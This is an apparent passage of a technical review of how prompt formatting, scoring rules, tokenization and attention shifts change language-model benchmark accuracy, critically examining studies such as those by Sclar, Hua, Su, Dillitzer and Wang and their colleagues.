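For NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, the paper's text gives a correlation of 0.40 instead of 0.59 under rule-based scoring. These correlations are coarse because there are only four models, and swapping two adjacent models in the ranking lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.8. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the order of the four open models remained unstable even under the judge. Adding the three closed models raises the correlation to 0.90.

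NarrativeQA is the clearest example of a scoring rule penalizing good answers. The rule counts the words that the output shares with the reference, so "Fifty years" gets only half credit when the reference is "50 years". On MATH, the rule-based score was as stable as the judge model's score because the parser simplifies expressions and recognizes equivalent ones. A careful rule can therefore remove the problem without a judge model.

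### What the twelve templates vary

Hua and colleagues had GPT-4o paraphrase the original prompts, so the multiple-choice templates differ simultaneously in the wording of the instruction, the symbols of the options and the way they request an answer. For example, one labels the options "Option A:" and asks for a reply in the form "I have chosen option [choice]", while another labels them "1." and ends with "Response:". Because no two of these templates differ by just one atomic change, comparing them does not isolate the effect of formatting.

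The MATH templates come closer to format changes, since most differ in field markers, such as "Problem::" and "\*\*Problem Statement\*\*" before the question or "Answer:" and "Solution:" after it, though each also has its own solved examples. Scores on MATH varied little under either rule. The results are therefore better evidence about paraphrased instructions than about separators and spaces.

The rule-based score for the multiple-choice benchmarks is also easy to misread. For ARC-Challenge, OpenbookQA and GPQA Diamond, Hua and colleagues ranked the options by log probability, so no output could be invalid. The general problem they describe, in which a rigid rule fails to recognize correct answers, therefore can't explain Gemma 2's range of 65 points through failed parsing.

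One plausible cause of the swings is where the evaluator reads the probabilities. Five of the twelve multiple-choice templates ask the model to begin its reply with words such as "I have chosen option" or "The answer is". A model that follows this instruction gives most of the next-token probability to "I" or "The", leaving a tiny remainder for all the option letters. How the letters rank at that point may have little to do with the letter the model would write a few words later. If the same letter always ranked first, accuracy on four-option questions would be near 25 percent, the lowest value that Gemma 2 reached. This explanation is a conjecture, because Hua and colleagues report averages and ranges rather than a result for each template.

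For these benchmarks, switching to the judge also meant that the model wrote out a reply instead of having its next-token probabilities read. The higher stability could come from that change or from the judge's more lenient grading. For NarrativeQA and MATH, both scores apply to written answers, so the comparison isolates the effect of grading more cleanly.

Three human annotators checked the judge on 50 questions from each benchmark, using one model's answers to all 12 templates. Their majority verdicts agreed closely with the judge's overall (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.92), but less closely on NarrativeQA (0.67).

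The same annotations show that the templates still changed many individual answers. On 27 percent of the questions, the answer was right under some of the 12 templates and wrong under others. This share was 14 percent on ARC-Challenge and 48 percent on GPQA Diamond, where the questions are much harder. Overall accuracy can still have a standard deviation of only half a point because gains on some questions offset losses on others.

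### Spreads that remain under probability ranking

Invalid answers cannot explain the accuracy spreads that Sclar and colleagues found under probability ranking, because that method always selects one of the valid options. Their evaluation is also less likely to have read the probabilities at the wrong position, as may have happened with Gemma 2. Their prompts contain at least one solved example in which the label directly follows the last field marker, so the model is likely to predict a label at the position where the evaluator reads the probabilities.

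The accuracies far below chance in tasks 280 and 297 support this. A ranking based on meaningless small probabilities would scatter its choices or favor one label, and either would give accuracy near chance on a task with balanced labels. If the labels are unbalanced, a constant preference for a rare label could produce such low scores. That preference would be a property of the model's output probabilities, though weak evidence of what the model knows, and a format that produces it would also make the generated answers worse.

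Ranking can still exaggerate or hide a swing. Suppose the correct option, D, has a probability of 0.30 in one format and option B has 0.29, and a different separator reverses them. The ranked answer changes from right to wrong, though each probability moved by only one percentage point. A format might also reduce the combined probability of all valid options from 95 to 5 percent without changing their order. Ranking accuracy would stay the same, but a user reading the generated text would notice the difference.

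Hua and colleagues also ran an older model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, with their paraphrased templates, and the results suggest that this distortion can be large. The model's average accuracy was 37 percent with rule-based scoring and 56 percent with the judge, and the standard deviation across templates fell from 14.1 to 1.8 points. They conclude that older models were no more inconsistent than newer ones, and that the variation came from the evaluation for both.

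This conclusion does not directly apply to the results of Sclar and colleagues. Llama-2-7B-Chat is fine-tuned for chat, while they tested LLaMA-2 models without this fine-tuning. Those base models had to continue a list of solved examples, whereas a chat model has to follow a new instruction. Their tasks and formats also differ from those of Hua and colleagues. Having a judge grade generated answers in the formats with the largest spreads would show how much of each spread a user would experience.

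Other scoring choices can affect a comparison of models more than the prompt does. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) scored 31 models with six schemes from educational testing, including one that rewards eliminating wrong options and one that lets the model try again after an error. Four of the schemes changed the ranking of the models more than rephrasing the standard prompt did. On ARC, these four also changed the ranking more than shuffling the options and replacing their letters with numbers did. However, the schemes reward different abilities, so a change in ranking is not necessarily a measurement error.

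### GPT-4o and the question mark

*A single character can make or break your LLM evals* reports that GPT-4o, a closed model from OpenAI, scored 78.59 percent on MMLU when the delimiter between solved examples was "@" and 32.97 percent when it was "?". This 45.6-point spread is larger than that of any open model in the study on this benchmark.

This result is based on generated text, unlike those for the open models, because Su and colleagues could not get the probabilities they needed from OpenAI. The standard filter in their evaluation software takes the first line of the output as the answer. It failed to parse GPT-4o's replies in preliminary tests, so they wrote their own. Their filter looks for a letter from A to D at the start of the output or after a phrase such as "the correct answer is". The letter may be in brackets, but it must be followed by a full stop, white space or the end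 of the text. The filter therefore accepts "D." and "D) Oxide" but rejects "D: Oxide" and letters in bold, which GPT-4o would mark with asterisks.

If a question mark between the examples makes GPT-4o more likely to reply in a form that the filter rejects, accuracy drops even if the model's choices stay the same. If every output with "@" was valid and accuracy among valid answers was 78.59 percent with both delimiters, then by $V \times A$ the filter would have to reject 58 percent of the outputs with "?" to produce the full drop. Su and colleagues do not report how many outputs the filter rejected, so the split between invalid and wrong answers is unknown.

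The other delimiters offer some indirect evidence. Accuracy falls below 61 percent only with "?" (33 percent) and ":" (49 percent). The remaining 28 span 17.6 points, close to the spreads of the open models. One would expect two outliers of this size if certain characters made the model reply in a different style, such as by commenting on the prompt's strange layout.

However, "?" also does badly when no filter is involved. With "?" as the delimiter, all four open models scored below their average across delimiters on MMLU, and Gemma 2 had its lowest score, 31 percent. On CommonsenseQA, "?" was the worst delimiter for three of the four models. These scores came from probability ranking, so a question mark between examples seems to interfere with the choice of answer itself, at least in these models.

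The exclamation mark shows the opposite pattern. It was the best delimiter on MMLU for three of the open models but the third worst for GPT-4o, at 61 percent. The difference could come from the model or from the change of scoring rule. Saving the raw outputs and sorting them into valid and invalid would settle which is responsible. The GPT-4o result shows that a delimiter can ruin the score in a realistic evaluation pipeline, but it is much weaker evidence about how the model chooses an answer than the size of the effect suggests.

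### The space before the answer letter

Ranking also requires the evaluator to decide which tokens count as the options. The right answer to the silicon item is D, but Llama 3.1 has separate tokens for "D" and " D" (with a leading space) and assigns a probability to each.

The tokens the evaluator compares depend on how the prompt ends. If it ends with "Answer:", the natural continuation is " D", with the space inside the token, so the evaluator compares the probabilities of " A", " B", " C" and " D". If the prompt ends with a space after the colon, that space becomes its own token, and the evaluator compares "A", "B", "C" and "D" instead. The completed text reads "Answer: D" in both cases.

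When a tokenizer processes the complete string "Answer: D", as it does with training text, it joins the space to the letter. The model therefore learns to predict " D" right after the colon. If the prompt ends with a trailing space, the model must instead predict "D" after a separate space token, a sequence that rarely occurs in training.

There is also an argument for the separate space, set out in *Mind the Gap*. Each letter in the list of options starts a line, so the list contains "D" and not " D". With a separate space, the answer token is identical to the one in the list. In Llama 3.1's table of token vectors, the cosine similarity (a measure of how closely two vectors point in the same direction) between "D" and itself is 1, and between "D" and another letter without a space it is about 0.3. When the answer token includes the space, its similarity to the letter in the list is about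 0.6 for the right letter and 0.2 for a wrong one. This smaller gap might make it harder to match the answer to the list.

*Mind the Gap* compares the two versions on MMLU for 15 open models, and all 15 are more accurate when the space is joined to the letter. The gains range from 0.1 to 2.5 points and are statistically significant for 13 of the models. They also change which model ranks first. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct leads Qwen 2.5 72B by 82.3 to 81.9 percent with the separate space, but Qwen leads by 83.2 to 82.6 percent with the joined version.

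The largest gap in the study is 11.7 points, for Qwen 2.5 72B. The paper's text reports this gap on HellaSwag, a benchmark where the model picks the most sensible ending to a short description. The detailed results list a gap of the same size on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, with the model's score rising from 63.3 to 75.0 percent. Most of the other gaps are far smaller.

One of the prompt variants that test the argument about matching tokens puts a space before every option letter, so that the list also contains " D". If matching mattered most, this would help the joined version and hurt the separate one. For Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy instead fell from 63.9 to 63.3 percent with the joined version and rose from 61.5 to 61.9 percent with the separate one. These differences are small, but they don't support the matching argument. The model's familiarity with the token sequence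 is the better explanation, although the study doesn't test it directly.

When numbers replace the letters, the gap disappears, and both versions score 62.2 percent. The Llama 3.1 tokenizer always keeps the space before a digit separate, so the two prompts become identical token sequences. With five solved examples, the gap for the same model is 1.9 points. When the model reasons step by step before answering, the gap is only 0.5 points and no longer significant. Writing out the reasoning probably makes the choice clear enough that a less familiar token at the end rarely reverses it.

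This effect could contribute to the swings Sclar and colleagues found, since many of their atomic changes add or remove a space after the last field marker. But it can't be the main cause of the biggest swings. Changing the space after a double colon had opposite effects on accuracy in tasks 317 and 904. If the prompts kept that space at the end, a penalty for a separate space token would fit the result for task 904 but contradict the one for task 317. Both accuracy changes are also much larger than any gap in *Mind the Gap*. The format changes alter separators throughout the prompt, including in the solved examples, not just the final token.

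### Spacing changes in program code

Program code lets researchers study tokenization without answer letters, option lists or a ranking. Compilers ignore many spaces, so adding or removing a space can change the tokens without changing what the program does. *TOKDRIFT* (Li, Deng and Nie, 2025) used this property to test nine models from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5-Coder and DeepSeek-Coder series, with 1.3 to 70 billion parameters.

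The models had to fix bugs, summarize code or translate between Java and Python. After summarizing a program, the model had to rebuild it from its own description. Automatic tests ran the resulting programs, so the wording of a reply did not affect whether it was marked correct. The authors applied 24 rewrite rules to the input, one at a time. Eighteen insert a space, for instance between a period and the name that follows, and six change the casing style of names, for instance from "sortedLst" to "sorted\_lst".

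In one example, the input contains ".factorial", which the tokenizer splits into ".factor" and "ial". Adding a space after the period changes the tokens to "." and " factorial", which keeps the word whole. The model translated the program incorrectly from the original input but correctly from the rewritten one.

Averaged over all nine models, the rules changed accuracy by between −2.9 and +0.3 points. Llama 3 8B had the biggest loss of any single model, dropping 8.3 points, from 43.2 to 34.9 percent, on Java programs with a space after every operator. With the same rule, the largest model of each series lost about 1 point or less. For the roughly 770 Java programs, the standard error of the difference would be 1 to 1.5 points if a tenth to a sixth of the outcomes changed. The 8.3-point loss is well beyond chance, but most of the changes of a point or two are not.

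Accuracy again understates how many individual results changed, so Li and colleagues also measured sensitivity, their term for the share of rewritten inputs whose outcome changed from correct to incorrect or the reverse. Sensitivity averaged 8.3 percent for the spacing rules and 9.3 percent for the naming rules. The lowest value for any model was 5.7 percent, for the largest Qwen model with the spacing rules.

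Outcomes changed more often when a rewrite caused the tokenizer to split a name differently. With the naming rules, the largest DeepSeek model had a sensitivity of 10.8 percent for programs with at least one differently split name and 6.6 percent for the others. This is only a correlation, because programs with many or long names are more likely to contain such a change and may also be harder. Outcomes also sometimes changed when every name was split the same way.

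Li and colleagues compared hidden states in the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to see where in the network the two versions of a program differ. At each layer, they computed the cosine similarity between the hidden states of the last token of each altered sequence before and after the rewrite. The similarity was close to 0 at the input, as expected when a token like "ial" is replaced by one like " factorial". For most rules, it rose and stayed high in the middle layers, then fell in the last layer.

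The middle layers thus appear to give both versions of the code a similar internal representation, which is consistent with more than nine in ten outcomes staying the same. But the model still carries some information about the formatting at this depth. In a plot of the remaining differences at a middle layer, those from naming rules and those from spacing rules formed separate groups, and so did the differences from individual rules.

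Two spacing rules were exceptions, with low similarity even in the middle layers: a space between an opening and a closing parenthesis, and a space between a closing parenthesis and a period. Li and colleagues report that these match the rules to which models are most sensitive, but their list of the most disruptive specific rules includes only the first.

The link to accuracy is weaker still in the model Li and colleagues examined. With a space between the parentheses, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model gained 0.8 points on Java and lost 2.1 on Python. With a space before the period, its accuracy on Java did not change. Gains and losses on individual programs may cancel out in these totals, but hidden states can evidently stay far apart without lowering accuracy. The researchers compared hidden states without copying any from one version into the other, so they cannot tell which differences,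 if any, caused an outcome to change.

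## How formatting changes shift attention

A new separator can affect how the model processes a question only through attention, the only mechanism that moves information between tokens. Shifts in attention are therefore an obvious possible cause of the part of the accuracy swings that scoring and tokenization don't explain, but it is hard to show that a particular shift lowers accuracy.

### One new token changes every weight

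Suppose that, at the last token of the silicon item, an attention head in the first layer gives a weight of 0.20 to a field marker earlier in the prompt and a total of 0.80 to all the other tokens. Replacing the marker with another token changes the key at that position, and therefore its score. The other scores stay the same if the number of tokens does.

The ratio $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ equals the exponential of the marker's score divided by the sum of the exponentials of all other scores. The change in score that turns a weight $\alpha$ into $\alpha'$ is therefore

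$$\Delta s = \ln\frac{\alpha'}{1-\alpha'} - \ln\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

Raising a token's attention weight from 0.20 to 0.25 moves the ratio of its weight to the other tokens' combined weight from 1/4 to 1/3, which requires a score increase of $\ln(4/3) \approx 0.29$. The other tokens now share 0.75 instead of 0.80, so each loses 6.25 percent of its weight and their proportions to one another stay the same. If the query and key vectors have 128 entries, a common length, the dot product used to compute the score has to rise by about 3.3.

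The same 0.29 increase in score would raise a weight of 0.50 to 0.57, but a weight of 0.01 only to 0.013 and a weight of 0.95 only to 0.96. Heads that divide their attention between a few tokens are therefore the easiest to disturb. Larger changes in score can redirect much of a head's attention. For example, an increase of 3 raises a weight from 0.05 to 0.51.

A format change that affects the last token, such as replacing the final colon with a hyphen, changes the head's query and can shift all its scores at once. But *Don't Lose Focus* (2026), a study of steering models through their queries, shows that the attention weights change only if the scores shift by different amounts for different keys. Adding 1 to every score, for example, multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by the same factor, which cancels.

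A marker can also gain attention when it is split into more tokens. Suppose the marker with a weight of 0.20 becomes two tokens, each with the old score. Each token gets a weight of 0.167, so the marker's total share of the head's attention rises from a fifth to a third, even though no score has increased.

The new token also brings a new value vector. If the token's attention weight is 0.20, the head's output changes by 0.20 times the difference between the new and old value vectors, even when all the weights stay the same. An attention map would not show this change because it displays only weights.

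### How a shift grows or fades across layers

In the first layer, the effect is confined to one key. Every token after the marker attends to it to some extent in that layer, so from the second layer on, the model computes those tokens' queries, keys and values from altered hidden states.

Small shifts in attention can compound when information passes through several steps. Suppose a delimiter attends to a solved example with a weight of 0.20, and the last token attends to the delimiter in a later layer, also with a weight of 0.20. Along this path, the example's share in the last token is 0.20 × 0.20, or 0.04. If both weights rise by 25 percent, to 0.25, the share rises by 56 percent, to 0.0625. With three such steps, the increase would be 95 percent. This calculation leaves out changes in the value vectors and the effects of the feed-forward blocks, so it only illustrates how the weights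 multiply.

Attention rollout applies the same idea to a whole network. It averages each layer's attention matrix with the identity matrix, to account for the part of a hidden state that stays in place, and multiplies the results across layers. *Tinted Frames* (Fan, Luo and colleagues, 2026) used it on vision-language models, which answer questions about images, to compare open-ended, yes/no and multiple-choice versions of the same question. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the early layers distributed attention over the image similarly for all three versions. The patterns diverged at roughly layers 12 to 22, and the difference persisted to the end of the network. The result shows that a difference in the prompt may not become visible in attention until halfway through the model, although rewriting a question as yes/no is a much larger change than replacing a separator.

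A shift in attention can also fade, because a single head contributes only a small part of a hidden state. When Li and colleagues reformatted program code, most differences between hidden states shrank in the middle layers.

### A dictionary lookup with different delimiters

Su and colleagues used an artificial task to find out why delimiters affected their benchmark scores so strongly, because in this task it is clear which tokens matter. The prompt lists keys with their values, and the model has to return the value for the key in the question. The accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B ranged from 0 to 95 percent depending on the delimiter. Su and colleagues do not say in the text which delimiters produced the lowest and highest accuracy.

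Su and colleagues then compared two delimiters, the newline and the space. For each prompt, they computed an "attention score" for the key the model had to find and compared it with the average score of the other keys. The target key's score was 25 percent higher with the newline than with the space, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance (t-test, t = 15.59). They conclude that a good delimiter steers the model's attention to the relevant part of the input.

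The choice between these two delimiters also matters on Banking77, where the same model sorts bank customers' questions into categories. Its accuracy varied between 20 and 80 percent depending on whether a space or a newline separated the examples. But the attention analysis covers only the lookup task, with one model and one pair of delimiters.

Su and colleagues computed their "attention scores" by feature ablation, using Captum, a software library for interpreting models. This method removes or replaces part of the input and measures how much the output changes, so the scores are not softmax weights. A higher score means the output depends more on the target key. The heads may have put more weight on that key, say 0.25 instead of 0.20, but the score could also have risen because the value vectors differed or because later layers used the information differently.

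Another drawback of feature ablation is that its scores depend on whether the model answers correctly. When the model finds the right entry, removing the target key destroys the answer, so the key gets a high score. Removing it changes little if the model has failed and output something unrelated. A format with higher accuracy will therefore tend to produce higher scores for the target key, whatever caused the higher accuracy. Much of the 25 percent may be due to the model succeeding more often.

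The large t-statistic does not help with this problem. It also gives little information about the size of the effect without the number of prompts, which Su and colleagues do not report. In a paired test, a value of 15.59 would mean an average difference of 1.56 standard deviations with 100 prompts, but only 0.16 with 10,000.

The lookup result is consistent with an attention explanation but gives little reason to prefer it to others, because the experiment didn't change the attention weights directly. If the space diverts attention from the target key, restoring the attention weights from the newline prompt should bring back correct answers, but this hasn't been tested.

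### Letter case and attention to the correct answer

Dillitzer and colleagues measured attention weights and varied letter case instead of delimiters. Their text experiments used two reasoning models and seven ordinary models with 1 to 14 billion parameters from the Llama 3, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen2.5 families. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, ARC-Challenge and SQuADv2, a reading test in which the answer is a phrase from a given passage.

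For each question, they located the correct answer in the prompt and changed the capitalization of the answer, the surrounding text, or both. They used 15 capitalization schemes, none of which altered words, punctuation or spacing. They then added up the attention weights on all tokens of the correct answer, averaged over the heads of the final layer. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with changes in attention averaged over the three benchmarks.

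| Correct answer | Rest of the prompt | Change in attention to the answer | MMLU-Pro accuracy | ARC-Challenge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | Original case | – | 39.1% | 88.0% |
| Uppercase | Lowercase | +2.05 points | 41.7% | 88.9% |
| Alternating (cOrReCt) | Original case | +2.77 points | 31.9% | 87.2% |
| Uppercase | Uppercase | +1.16 points | 39.6% | 88.0% |
| Lowercase | Alternating | below +0.4 points | 38.2% | 81.2% |

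Alternating case drew the most attention to the correct answer but lowered MMLU-Pro accuracy by 7 points. Uppercase drew less attention but raised accuracy. The contrast is even stronger in Llama-3.1-8B, where alternating case surrounded by lowercase text raised attention to the correct answer on ARC-Challenge from 3.4 to 5.3 percent, while accuracy fell from 73 to 42 percent.

Accuracy can also change when attention barely changes. On ARC-Challenge, Qwen lost almost 7 points (last row of the table) while its attention to the answer went from 6.1 to 6.2 percent. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, lowercasing the entire prompt changed attention to the target by only 0.004 points but raised the share of solved problems from 11.9 to 17.0 percent.

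Some of these differences come from only a few questions. Every ARC-Challenge accuracy in the study is a multiple of 1/117, which suggests a sample of 117 questions. Qwen's loss of almost 7 points would then amount to eight questions, and its gain from uppercase to one. The MMLU-Pro figures fit a sample of about 1,200 questions, so a drop of 7 points there is much larger than chance would explain.

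Dillitzer and colleagues suggest that alternating case harms accuracy because it draws so much attention that too little is left for the rest of the prompt. One head in layer 24 gave the answer 18.9 points more attention, but the increase across the whole layer was 2.78 points, so the other tokens lost only about 3 percent of their attention on average. The model may instead have trouble recognizing the word it is attending to. The Llama 3 tokenizer has a single token for "running" but splits "RuNnInG" into five, and fragments like "Ru" and "In" carry little of the word's meaning. The hidden states in Qwen's layer 24 also fit this explanation: their cosine similarity to those for normal text was 0.50 with an uppercase answer and 0.34 with an alternating one. The experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

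### How much of the attention comes from extra tokens

Splitting also affects the measurement, because the study adds up the weights on all tokens of the answer. An answer that splits into more tokens gets more attention even if no score rises. In Qwen's ARC-Challenge results, alternating case raised attention to the answer from 6.1 to 10.4 percent. If the new tokens had the same average score as the old ones, splitting the answer into 79 percent more tokens would be enough to produce this increase.

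Dillitzer and colleagues argue against this explanation by comparing two schemes that both put the answer in alternating case. The prompt becomes 10.8 percent longer than the original with an uppercase context and only 4.4 percent longer with a lowercase one, yet attention to the answer rises by similar amounts, 2.44 and 2.75 points. But the difference in length comes from the context, so the comparison doesn't show how splitting the answer affects attention.

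A separate, more convincing check used only those sentences, from a set of 500 short ones, in which recasing a word did not change the number of tokens. Attention to the recased word still rose by 2.35 points with alternating case and by 0.54 points with uppercase. The paper states that the token IDs were also unchanged, which cannot be right, because a model that receives identical tokens computes identical attention weights. Presumably only the number of tokens was constant. If so, casing attracts attention even without splitting words into more tokens. For uppercase, though, the increase was only about a quarter of the 2 points measured on the benchmarks, where the texts were also much longer.

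### Uppercase as a hint

The rise in accuracy with uppercase has a simpler explanation than attention. In a multiple-choice question, these schemes put only the correct option in capitals, so a model that favors whichever option stands out would score higher without understanding the question any better.

The results for the full set of models fit this explanation well. Putting only the correct answer in uppercase, with the surrounding text in lowercase, raised MMLU-Pro accuracy in all seven ordinary models, by 2.5 to 15.3 points. Putting the entire prompt in uppercase, which doesn't single out any option, changed accuracy by between −1.5 and +0.5 points.

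In another test, Dillitzer and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B neutral sentences and asked which single word had received its primary focus. With normal casing, the model named a preselected word in 12.6 percent of trials. When that word was in capitals and the rest in lowercase, the model named it in 93 percent. These answers are poor evidence of where the model's attention weights lie, but they show that the model is much more likely to pick a word that is capitalized when it has to pick one.

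Alternating case also marks the correct option, yet it usually lowers accuracy, so making the answer stand out is not enough to raise accuracy. The model may treat capitals as emphasis and irregular letters as an error. Putting a wrong option in capitals would test this, but none of the 15 schemes does so. If accuracy dropped, that would mean capitals act as a hint and the gains from capitalizing the correct answer are mostly an artifact of the design.

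Dillitzer and colleagues changed the letter case of the correct answer so they would know exactly where to look for a shift in attention. That is reasonable for studying attention, but it makes the accuracy results hard to apply to prompt formats. Real formats don't depend on which option is correct, and none of the schemes changes the case of field markers alone. The scheme closest to an ordinary format change, uppercase throughout, had small effects. Similarly, Sclar and colleagues found no strong overall effect of field-name casing.

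### The apparent stability of reasoning models

Dillitzer and colleagues credit the reasoning phase with making Qwen3-4B-Thinking and gpt-oss-20B almost insensitive to casing, but their results do not support this conclusion.

Without any recasing, gpt-oss-20B scored 0.33 percent on MMLU-Pro and 0.85 percent on ARC-Challenge, and Qwen3-4B-Thinking scored 3.74 and 6.84 percent. Guessing would give about 25 percent on ARC-Challenge. Such low scores suggest that the evaluation missed most of the models' answers, perhaps because it checked for an option before they had finished writing out their reasoning. An accuracy of 0.33 percent can't fall by more than a third of a point. Qwen3-4B-Thinking's ARC-Challenge score was the same under every scheme.

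The largest average shift in attention was 0.23 points in Qwen3-4B-Thinking and 0.07 points in gpt-oss-20B, far below the 2.77 points in Qwen2.5-7B. The reasoning phase cannot explain why these shifts were small, because the researchers measured attention before the models produced their first token, and therefore before any reasoning.

The shifts are also small because these models gave the answer little attention to begin with. On ARC-Challenge, alternating case raised attention to the answer from 0.6 to 1.0 percent in Qwen3-4B-Thinking and from 6.1 to 10.4 percent in Qwen2.5-7B. Both rose by roughly two thirds, although rounding makes the smaller figures imprecise. This study therefore adds little evidence that reasoning makes models more robust to formatting, though other studies may still show that it does.

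### Attention weights as an explanation

When a format lowers accuracy, attention weights are worth examining because large shifts away from relevant text can, in principle, cause errors. If the weight on the correct option were zero in every head at every later position, no information about that option could reach the last token.

However, an attention weight measures how strongly a head attends to a position, not what that position adds to the head's output. A token with a weight of 0.60 and a value vector of length 0.1 adds a vector of length 0.06. A token with a weight of 0.20 and a value vector of length 1 adds a vector of length 0.20, which is more than three times as long. In deeper layers, a position also holds information from many earlier tokens, so a head that attends to "Oxide" may be drawing on information other than the word itself.

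Averaging attention over heads makes interpretation even harder. Suppose one of a layer's 32 heads finds the right option, and a format change cuts its weight on that option from 0.9 to 0.1. This could ruin the answer, but it would lower the layer's average by only 0.025. The average would fall by the same amount if all 32 heads were irrelevant to the answer and each lost 0.025, which might have no effect.

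*Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) shows, in a setting other than formatting, that average attention can be a misleading guide to what changes a model's behavior. It compares five kinds of intervention on a failing model. The intervention that received the most attention had no effect on behavior, while the only effective one received less. The comparison covers 36 matched cases and averages attention across all heads in one layer, so a single head might still have mattered.

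The casing experiments suggest the same thing. The researchers changed the casing and observed changes in both attention and accuracy, which is evidence that casing affects both. But they did not change attention separately, so casing may have affected accuracy in some other way. Dillitzer and colleagues list causal mediation analysis, which would separate the effect through attention from other effects, as future work.

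### Setting attention back

To test whether a shift in attention causes a loss, a researcher can combine the weights from the good run with the values from the poor one. For a single head at one position, the patched output is

$$z_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}^{\text{good}}\, v_j^{\text{poor}}$$

If accuracy recovers, the attention weights caused at least part of the loss. If it doesn't, either the cause lies elsewhere or the attention weights from the better format only help when combined with that format's value vectors.

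*Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026) reports such an experiment on looped transformers, which pass a text through the same layers several times. The researchers ran the model twice on the same input and steered its internal state in one of the runs. Steering raised accuracy from 39.2 to 99.7 percent. Copying only the attention weights from the steered run into the unsteered one raised accuracy to 61.6 percent, which recovers 37 percent of the gain. Copying the unsteered weights into the steered run lowered accuracy to 68.1 percent, which removes 52 percent of the gain. Attention weights therefore accounted for a substantial part of the effect, but not all of it. In a second model, Ouro, the steered weights alone produced 248 correct answers out of 256, almost as many as the 251 under full steering. The share that attention explains can evidently differ a lot between models and tasks.

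*Tinted Frames* studies a change closer to prompt formatting. On one of its two datasets, Qwen2.5-VL-7B directed 19 percent of its attention to the relevant part of the image when a question was open-ended, but about 12 percent when it was yes/no and 13 percent when it was multiple-choice. Fan and colleagues could not copy attention weights directly between versions of a question, because the versions contain different tokens. Instead, they scaled the weights in the yes/no and multiple-choice versions to bring them closer to the open-ended level.

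One intervention raised total attention to the image. The other kept this total constant and moved attention within the image toward the relevant region. The table shows each one's accuracy gain in percentage points on a general dataset (GQA) and on a harder one with small details in large images (V\*).

| Intervention | GQA, yes/no | GQA, multiple-choice | V\*, yes/no | V\*, multiple-choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
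| More attention to the whole image | about +0.2 | about +0.2 | +2.7 | +1.6 |
| More attention to the relevant region | about +1.3 | about +1.3 | +2.0 | +2.9 |

The V\* gains are uncertain because that dataset has only 300 questions. If an intervention changes the correctness of one answer in ten, the standard error of the difference is 1.8 points. The GQA test used 10,000 questions, so its 1.3-point gain is probably real.

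Fan and colleagues call the shift in attention the main cause of the lower accuracy. Their gains do not establish this, because the text doesn't give the full accuracy gap between the versions, so we can't tell how much of it was recovered. The intervention on the relevant region also uses the dataset's record of where the relevant object is. Like capitalizing a correct option, this gives the model information about the answer, and it might help even where the wording of the question had done no harm. Applying the same boost to open-ended questions would show how much of the gain comes from this information. Raising attention to the whole image gives the model no such information, and it produced almost no gain on GQA.

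They also trained eight extra tokens to make attention in the yes/no and multiple-choice versions resemble attention in the open-ended one. Average accuracy on four selected benchmarks rose from 62.5 to 64.0 percent, but only to 62.6 percent when they left out the part of the training objective that aligned attention. The gain therefore seems to come from the alignment, though trained tokens can change much more inside a model than its attention weights.

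None of these experiments restores attention weights after a change of separator, field-name casing or delimiter in a text-only model. Delimiter swaps would be a good place to start because, when both delimiters are single tokens that do not merge with their neighbors, the two prompts have the same number of tokens. A researcher can then copy the weights position by position, without the multipliers that Fan and colleagues needed.

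*How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026), a study of how persuasive text changes a model's answers, describes two tests that would suit this purpose. The researchers first copy the output of an early attention layer from one prompt into another and record how the attention weights of selected later heads change. In the replay test, they insert only these new weights into an otherwise untouched run to see whether the effect still appears. In the freezing test, they copy the early output again but hold the later weights at their old values to see whether the effect disappears. For the newline and the space in the dictionary task, replay would show whether the newline's weights are enough to restore the right answers, and freezing would show whether the newline's advantage depends on them.

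## How formatting changes alter the tokens that carry context

A shift in attention should do the most damage when it involves a token that holds information about many others. The anchor hypothesis says that field markers, delimiters and label words are such tokens. Take this prompt for sorting film reviews:

```
Review: A slow start, but a lovely film.
Sentiment: Positive

Review: I left after ten minutes.
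Sentiment: Negative

Review: The jokes still work.
Sentiment:
```

Here, the early layers would gather content from the first review into "Positive" and the line breaks after it. In the later layers, the last colon would draw on these few positions instead of every word of both reviews.

A new format could disturb this process in two places. A different marker may collect less information from the review, or information from different parts of it. Even if the marker collects the same information, later tokens may attend to it less or use different information from it.

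This account explains a loss of accuracy only if anchors carry information that the model uses, a format change alters that information, and the alteration causes the wrong answers. Nearly all published experiments test the first of these claims.

### Label words as gathering points

Wang and colleagues first looked for anchors with a saliency score, which multiplies each attention weight by the gradient of the loss with respect to that weight:

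$$I_l = \left|\sum_h A_{h,l} \odot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A_{h,l}}\right|$$

Here $A_{h,l}$ is the matrix of attention weights of head $h$ in layer $l$, $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, which is high when the model gives the right label a low probability, and $\odot$ multiplies the matrices entry by entry. The product estimates how much the loss would change if a weight fell to zero. A weight of 0.30 with a gradient of −0.5 scores 0.15, while a weight of 0.05 with a gradient of −4 scores 0.20, so a connection with less attention can matter more. Two heads with opposite effects cancel out because the formula sums over the heads before taking the absolute value.

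They computed these scores for GPT2-XL, a model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters, on four classification tasks with one solved example per class. In the shallow layers, connections from an example's text to its label word had high scores, while connections from the label words to the last token had low scores. In the deep layers, connections from the label words to the last token had the highest scores.

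They tested the gathering step by blocking the label words' attention to earlier text, five layers at a time, in GPT2-XL and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. This changed the outputs considerably in the first five layers, but changed little in the last five layers or when applied to randomly chosen other words. The same pattern appeared in LLaMA-33B when the labels were just "A" and "B", so an anchor need not be a meaningful word.

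The blocking experiment measured how often the output stayed the same, not how often it was correct. For one news article labeled "World", the model still ranked "World" first among the labels after the blocking, but its five most probable next tokens were a line break, "The", "Google", an end-of-text marker and "A", none of which is a label. Scoring by the highest-ranked label would count this answer as correct, while matching the generated text to the label would count it as wrong. Damage to an anchor can therefore lower the share of valid answers without changing which label the model ranks first.

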